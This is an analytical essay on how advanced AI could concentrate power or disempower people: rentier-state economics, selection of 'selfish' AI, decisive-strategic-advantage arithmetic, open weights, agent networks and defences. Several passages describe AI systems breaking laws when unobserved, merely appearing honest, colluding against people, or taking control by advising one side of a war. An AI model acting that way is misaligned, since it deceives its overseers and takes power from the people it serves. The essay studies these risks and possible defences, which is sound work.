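Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike that halves those taxes costs the government 40 per cent of its income, so it has to negotiate. AI then takes over most work, and the government raises £200 billion, of which only £20 billion comes from people. The same strike now costs it 5 per cent. Public services may improve because the budget has doubled, but citizens have lost most of their bargaining power to the AI companies that supply the other £180 billion.

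The government then reviews its spending on universities. Graduates used to repay the cost through their taxes, but a new data centre now brings in more tax revenue. Funding can fall even if no minister dislikes students. If the students protest, surveillance software identifies the organisers early, and no police officer has to decide whether to obey an order to arrest them. Elections continue, though ministers increasingly rely on AI to write and explain laws.

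The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It hardly taxes its people, so it needs their consent less, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so where a state's income comes from does not determine its politics. Norway is an imperfect test, because it still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

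Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most no longer work and none will be conscripted, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from everyone else's bargaining power, since workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. That is probably part of the explanation, but the example still shows that people can keep a claim on the state after it stops needing their work, at least while it still needs other people's labour.

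### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, adds a reason to expect the AI systems themselves to get worse. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish systems, by which he means systems whose behaviour spreads them at people's expense, intentionally or not.

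He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will sometimes do better. Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose 99 of every 100 sales agents obey the law at first, and in each round companies increase the number of lawful agents by 10 per cent and of lawbreaking agents by 20 per cent. After about 53 rounds, or less than four and a half years at one round a month, half of all agents are lawbreakers.

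In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) argues that Hendrycks treats AI systems like wild animals when they are more like domestic ones. Blind selection produces selfishness, he says, but breeders who control reproduction can produce friendly dogs. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release, and customers want systems that are safe and helpful. Competition made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. In the sales example, fines that cut the lawbreakers' growth below 10 per cent would reverse the result.

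This is a good reply to the claim that competition always favours selfishness. But breeders can only select for what they can see, as Darwin says in a passage Boudry quotes. A company can easily see whether an agent increases sales, but may find it much harder to tell whether the agent is honest. For this reason, Hendrycks expects systems that merely appear useful to spread. Breeders also choose what suits them, and some breed dogs to be aggressive. An AI that serves its owner perfectly could still help that owner do without everyone else, and that is enough for gradual disempowerment.

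Boudry accepts that AI would become dangerous if it reproduced without human control. His reassurance therefore weakens as developers rely more on AI to design its successors.

### Ownership, votes, law and AI delegates

People who lose their wages could live on income from AI companies if they owned shares in them. But many people own little, and even owning a lot may not be enough to keep influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In a fast-growing economy, today's assets can soon become a small part of total wealth.

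The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but it would also make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. A government that pays most people's income has great power over them because it can threaten to stop paying. Redistribution therefore protects people only if something else holds the government accountable.

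Votes are the obvious way for people to keep influence, because they don't depend on anyone's usefulness. The pensioners show that they can be worth a lot. But somebody has to carry out the result. A president who loses an election usually leaves partly because soldiers and officials would not obey him if he stayed, but an automated army might obey him. Voters also form their opinions within a culture that AI may increasingly shape, so Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would solve the problem.

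Laws could require people to make critical decisions, or stop AI systems from owning property. Such laws usually reduce efficiency, and the more they reduce it, the more companies gain by evading them. A country with these laws may also fall behind one without them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps, which could still be valuable if they last long enough for people to find something better.

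Personal AI delegates could also represent people directly. They could read every planning proposal, negotiate with companies and lobby politicians as fast as the systems on the other side. Kulveit and colleagues list this among the ideas worth developing. It would help people who have rights but no time to defend them. But a delegate would have to serve its user's interests, not those of the company that runs it. Even then, it might get nothing for its user, however well it negotiated, if the state and companies no longer needed anything from her.

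These protections are strongest if people set them up while they still have bargaining power. For example, a constitutional right to a share of AI profits would be much easier to win while the government still needs workers.

Another reply is that AI may never replace enough people for them to lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. If AI stalled while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power. The criticism is fair, though AI progress showed no sign of stalling in late 2026.

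### Evidence from jobs

If AI is starting to replace people, young workers should be among the first affected, because companies can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. In "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

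Findings from other countries are mixed. "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total employment in those occupations has not visibly fallen. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (Head Topics, November 2026).

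This evidence fits the early stages of gradual disempowerment, but it also fits ordinary technological change in which young people move into different work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies may stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make replacement more likely and could erode the skills needed to supervise AI. A fall in hiring limited to beginners would fit that warning. Better tests would be a lasting fall in labour's share of national income, or a rise in the share of major business decisions that AI makes. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track both.

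### Evidence from persuasion

In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion, although their objection that donors often give willingly still applies.

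Slow, hidden AI persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, "Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views", November 2026). Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

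The small effect is reassuring about chatbots that quietly push a political line, but the experiment covered only one policy, and the chatbot had to wait for users to raise it. In cultural disempowerment, AI would supply much of what people read, watch and discuss for years, which no experiment has tested. The 21-point effect is more worrying, because a government or company may be able to change people's minds openly, just by getting them to talk to its chatbot.

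## Would gradual change prevent a single dominant system?

Gradual change would make a single dominant system less likely, but it wouldn't rule one out. If AI improves slowly, a developer a few months ahead has only slightly better AI than its rivals, who have time to copy it, buy access to it or join forces. But the leading developer can still buy up its rivals or take over a state. Fast progress can also leave power divided if many groups share in it. A world with many powerful AI systems has its own dangers.

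### How a small lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) links fast growth to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises the argument as depending on the gap in capability between the leading project and the next one. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. That lead means a small gap in capability if a technology takes decades to mature, but it could mean a huge one if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in weeks.

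If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Capability has no natural unit, so suppose it means the amount of research an AI can do in a day.

| Capability doubles every | Value of a three-month lead | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
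| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| Month | 8 times | 64 times |

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's stays the same. If progress accelerates, the ratio grows, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is 1.2 times as capable as a rival three months behind. After its eighth doubling it is 4.7 times as capable, and after its twelfth, 32 times. This is why Bostrom thinks a second project could begin its own rapid growth before the first has finished and still be far less capable when the first reaches superintelligence.

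Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks even fairly gradual growth could lead to a single dominant system. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues by analogy, imagining AI progress that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of between four months and three years would then be worth as much as a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he said one of his key arguments was importantly flawed and offered an improved version.

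The 1991 Gulf War shows that a technological lead of a few decades can outweigh a large army. *The free world must prevail*, from Situational Awareness, points out that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and lost to a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. But the coalition had also spent years building its aircraft and missiles, and a lead in design alone would not have supplied them.

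### The case for gradual, shared growth

Hanson doubts that one project could pull so far ahead. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asks how a small team could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, when everyone else is also trying hard. The team would need a very big discovery about how to design AI, and Hanson thinks such discoveries are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reasons that most innovation consists of many small improvements. He also worked as an AI researcher for nine years and never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

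Hanson's experience predates modern neural networks. The transformer, the design behind most language models, was a big step, but its inventors at Google published it in 2017 and other companies soon used it. The example therefore counts against his premise but supports his conclusion. Leading developers now publish much less about their methods, so the next big step may spread more slowly.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expects weaker AI to transform the world before anyone builds a very powerful system. The first such system would then have strong competitors. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even this slow takeoff would involve growth of about 19 per cent a year. Bostrom, in definitions collected by AI Impacts, calls a takeoff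 slow if it lasts decades or centuries and moderate if it lasts months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff could therefore be Bostrom's moderate one, and people who use different labels may expect similar speeds.

In a reply published with Grace's summary, Christiano also estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then match that of a $10 trillion economy, which is still a modest share of the world total. A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

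These numbers are less reassuring now that AI budgets are so much larger. A company that spends $200 billion a year would need only a 50-fold gain to reach $10 trillion, and a six-month lead would give it a 64-fold gain if capability doubled every month.

Christiano also considered a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research came to be most of what matters, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, and it would require most people not to see the change coming. Investors and governments have seen it coming, so this route to dominance is less plausible than it was in 2014.

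### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that a follower repeats the leader's work at the leader's pace. In practice, the follower can learn from the leader's papers and products, or hire the leader's staff. Theft can end a lead immediately, because a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original, but the thief still needs enough chips to run it and may not know how to build the next version.

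A leader may also prefer to sell its technology. A technology is more useful when more people use it, so its inventors usually earn more by selling or leasing it than by keeping it to themselves. Grace gives the example of someone who invents writing alone. Hoarding it would probably have been a mistake, even though it might look like a path to power. Customers who buy access to a model also gain some of the leader's advantage, although the company can cut off their access.

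Physical bottlenecks also matter. An AI that does 64 times as much research doesn't give its owner 64 times as many power stations or drones. Somebody has to build the factories first, and rivals can see them being built. The need for factories gives people less protection from cyberattacks and persuasion, which require little manufacturing.

Weaker rivals can form an alliance. If the leader is twice as strong as each of five rivals, the five together are 2.5 times as strong as the leader. Pooling strength works well for soldiers and factories but less well for ideas, since five average chess players who consult each other will still lose to a grandmaster.

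Alliances can help the leader too. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, helped by disease and by many local people who wanted to overthrow their rulers. In the discussion of Grace's summary, Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could likewise advise one side in a human war and end up in charge.

Finally, a group may have a great advantage and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not try to conquer the world. Perhaps it had too few bombs to succeed, but American leaders also had moral objections and a lot to lose. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more willing than a human group to use such an advantage.

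### Slow takeovers and shared explosions

Gradual change can still produce a single dominant system if one competitor grows faster than the others for long enough. If two companies start out equal and one grows by 50 per cent a year while the other grows by 30, the first will be about four times as large after ten years and more than 17 times as large after twenty. The leader can also buy its competitors. Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining by 1880, largely by buying other refiners and without any sudden breakthrough.

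The US government was able to break up Standard Oil in 1911 because it was stronger than the company. This remedy fails if the company controls the state. An AI developer could gain that control gradually if the army, the tax system and the civil service all came to depend on its models. The state could also take over the developers. Bostrom notes that a government can more easily nationalise the most successful AI projects than ban them all, and a government that merged them would turn several leading projects into one.

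A single world order, or singleton, could form even without an AI breakthrough. Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and he thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. So could a moral code that rewarded people for cooperating only with others who followed it. Some singletons would let many independent groups pursue their own goals under a few common rules.

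Fast growth, on the other hand, does not have to produce a singleton. If ten countries ran copies of the same AI on similar amounts of hardware, and its capability doubled every month, all ten would advance together. The AI might be far more capable than humanity, but its copies would work for different owners. So gradual growth is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to keep power divided. It mainly gives people more time to respond to whoever is ahead.

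### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to use that time to make attacks harder. He named his approach "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other things. He argues that small groups can stay independent where defence is easier than attack. Switzerland's mountains, for example, made it hard to invade.

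Technology could provide similar protection. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light could stop viruses from spreading indoors, and mathematical proofs could show that important software is free of certain kinds of security flaws. None of this requires a central authority to decide who is trustworthy, because a clean-air system protects a school from airborne pathogens no matter who releases them.

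The Foresight Institute built its second scenario, the companion to the Tool AI pathway, on this idea. In it, towns have solar panels and batteries that earn money by trading electricity with the grid and disconnect when the grid fails. Local farms supplement the national food supply. The institute concedes that rich communities could afford much better backup than poor ones. A commenter objects that storing several days' electricity in batteries is too expensive, and that growing food in containers under artificial light is very inefficient.

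These measures would make a country harder to attack or blackmail. They would do much less against a company that became dominant by selling better products, because it would not need to attack or blackmail anyone.

In January 2025 Buterin also suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became dangerous, to give defences time to catch up. Whoever controlled this mechanism would have enormous power, so he proposed requiring chips to get regular approval from several international bodies.

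### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights divides power more directly, because even a small country can then adapt the model without permission from an American or Chinese company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated banning open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

But open weights give people a finished model without the means to make the next one. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data. If the developer stops publishing, its users keep the old model and fall behind. They also need hardware to run it. Amazon's open model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up more than a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. Even if everybody has the same model, a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many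 copies.

### Networks that become one system

Keeping every AI system limited might not be enough either. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general AI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can do together what none of them can do alone. They illustrate this with a financial report:

1. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B for data.
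2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts revenue and profit figures from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures.
5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

This resembles Drexler's AI services, but nobody has to design the whole system. Agents that can find and pay each other could gradually take on more kinds of work until the network they form is general. The network could also become general suddenly if someone introduces a better coordinator. People might still do narrow jobs that agents hand out, while the network sets the objectives.

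If a network of AI agents became dominant, people might not notice at first. A developer can test a single model before release, but a network has no release date to prompt such a test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, and for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) sets out institutions for an economy of AI agents, but its design cannot yet detect such clusters.

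Much depends on what kind of market the agents trade in. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies markets by whether people plan them or they arise spontaneously, and by whether they are sealed off from the human economy or open to it. If nobody intervenes, agents will take part in the ordinary economy.

Tomašev and colleagues would rather have AI agents trade in a restricted market. Each agent would have a verified owner and put down a deposit, which it would lose if it did harm. Trading would slow automatically when activity spiked, and regulators would limit how much computing power any agent or group could accumulate. They think this could be easier to govern than one powerful AI, because inspectors can follow messages and payments between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model.

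The fence makes agents less useful, because they need to affect the outside world to be of use. Someone also has to run it, and a company, a government or the network itself might capture the controls. Capturing them would be the easiest way to seize power, even though the institution running the fence is meant to keep power divided.

### How concentrated is AI now?

AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, but none has a large public lead. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, counts four substantial providers of closed models and many more developers of open ones. The Government Office for Science expects frontier AI to stay highly concentrated towards 2030, while slightly less advanced abilities become cheap and widely available.

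Several researchers have measured the gap between open and closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each major open model's score. Epoch AI averaged the gap since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla used METR's time horizons. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot easily train for.

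| Source | What it compares | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Ergo, the best American open model, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
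| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The private tests suggest that the headline figures slightly overstate open models' ability. The lag also hasn't shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. If progress has sped up since 2024, the same lag now means a bigger gap in ability.

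By Mozilla's figures, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and open models lag by 4.4 months, which puts closed models ahead by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When a closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about 7 hours. That lead is commercially useful but far from a decisive strategic advantage. If the doubling time fell to a month, the same lag would put closed models ahead by a factor of 21.

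Spending on computing is also concentrated in the largest technology companies, which together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment. Few governments could match that. Yet Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes the Chinese developer Moonshot as competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. Higher spending has not given any company a safe lead in the quality of its models, though it does pay for the chips to run many more of them.

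The biggest gap in this evidence is unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, a rival that seems three months behind is six months behind. With a doubling time of three months, that would raise the leader's advantage from two times to four times.

Such models can already do things that matter to governments. "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. So the public didn't know how far AI capabilities had advanced, but two companies had reached a similar level at around the same time.

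### Races, misuse and war

If there are several leaders, they are likely to race each other. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers who cannot tell safe agents from unsafe ones will choose the unsafe ones. Safety certificates could help if customers were willing to pay more for certified agents.

Countries may race for the same reason companies do. A shorter doubling time makes each month of lead more valuable and gives the country that is behind a reason to attack early. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and a frightened government might bomb a rival's data centre for a similar reason.

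Misuse gets more likely as more groups have powerful AI. If each group with a dangerous model has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the yearly risk is about 0.5 per cent with five groups and about 63 per cent with 1,000. This is the best argument for limiting the most dangerous abilities to a few groups, even at some risk that those groups become too powerful.

Buterin proposes stronger defences so that the attacks fail. In the same example, defences that stop 99 attempts in 100 would cut the yearly risk with 1,000 groups from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. In a 2025 reply to the "AI 2027" scenario, he objected that in such stories the attacking AI has advanced new technology while its victims have only today's defences. In his view, if AI can cure most diseases, people should also be able to use it to detect and block an engineered virus.

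This is a good objection to scenarios in which only one side improves, but defences have to reach users in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Faster updates would solve this particular problem, at least for people who install them promptly.

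### Collusion, and harm without a culprit

Several AI systems might also work together against people, even without an explicit agreement. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, by reacting to each other's prices. Copies of one model might cooperate especially easily, since they have the same training and might have the same goals.

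Drexler again proposes using varied systems, because collusion between them is harder. Developers can also give them different information, limit their communication and reward them for exposing each other. Suppose each of ten reviewers has an 80 per cent chance of going along with a dangerous plan. All ten would go along about 11 per cent of the time if their choices were independent, but 80 per cent of the time if they were copies of one model that always chose alike. The defence therefore works best with many different models, and companies weaken it when they build everything on the same one or two.

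In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes how automated companies could endanger people without colluding. In his scenario, companies hand more and more of their management to AI because those that do so grow faster. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, making machines and materials for further production. People find it increasingly hard to tell whether this benefits them, or to stop it. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

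No system in this story tries to harm anyone, and removing any one of them wouldn't help. If a company refuses to automate the next step, a competitor does. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because the outcome doesn't depend on which agent fills each role. The story is close to gradual disempowerment, but people die rather than only losing influence.

Ordinary legal remedies would be hard to apply to such a case. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents as courts treat a corporation, which is liable as a whole even if no single employee is to blame. That would help where a court can identify the group and the harm, but in Critch's story the group is most of the economy, and every sale may be legal.
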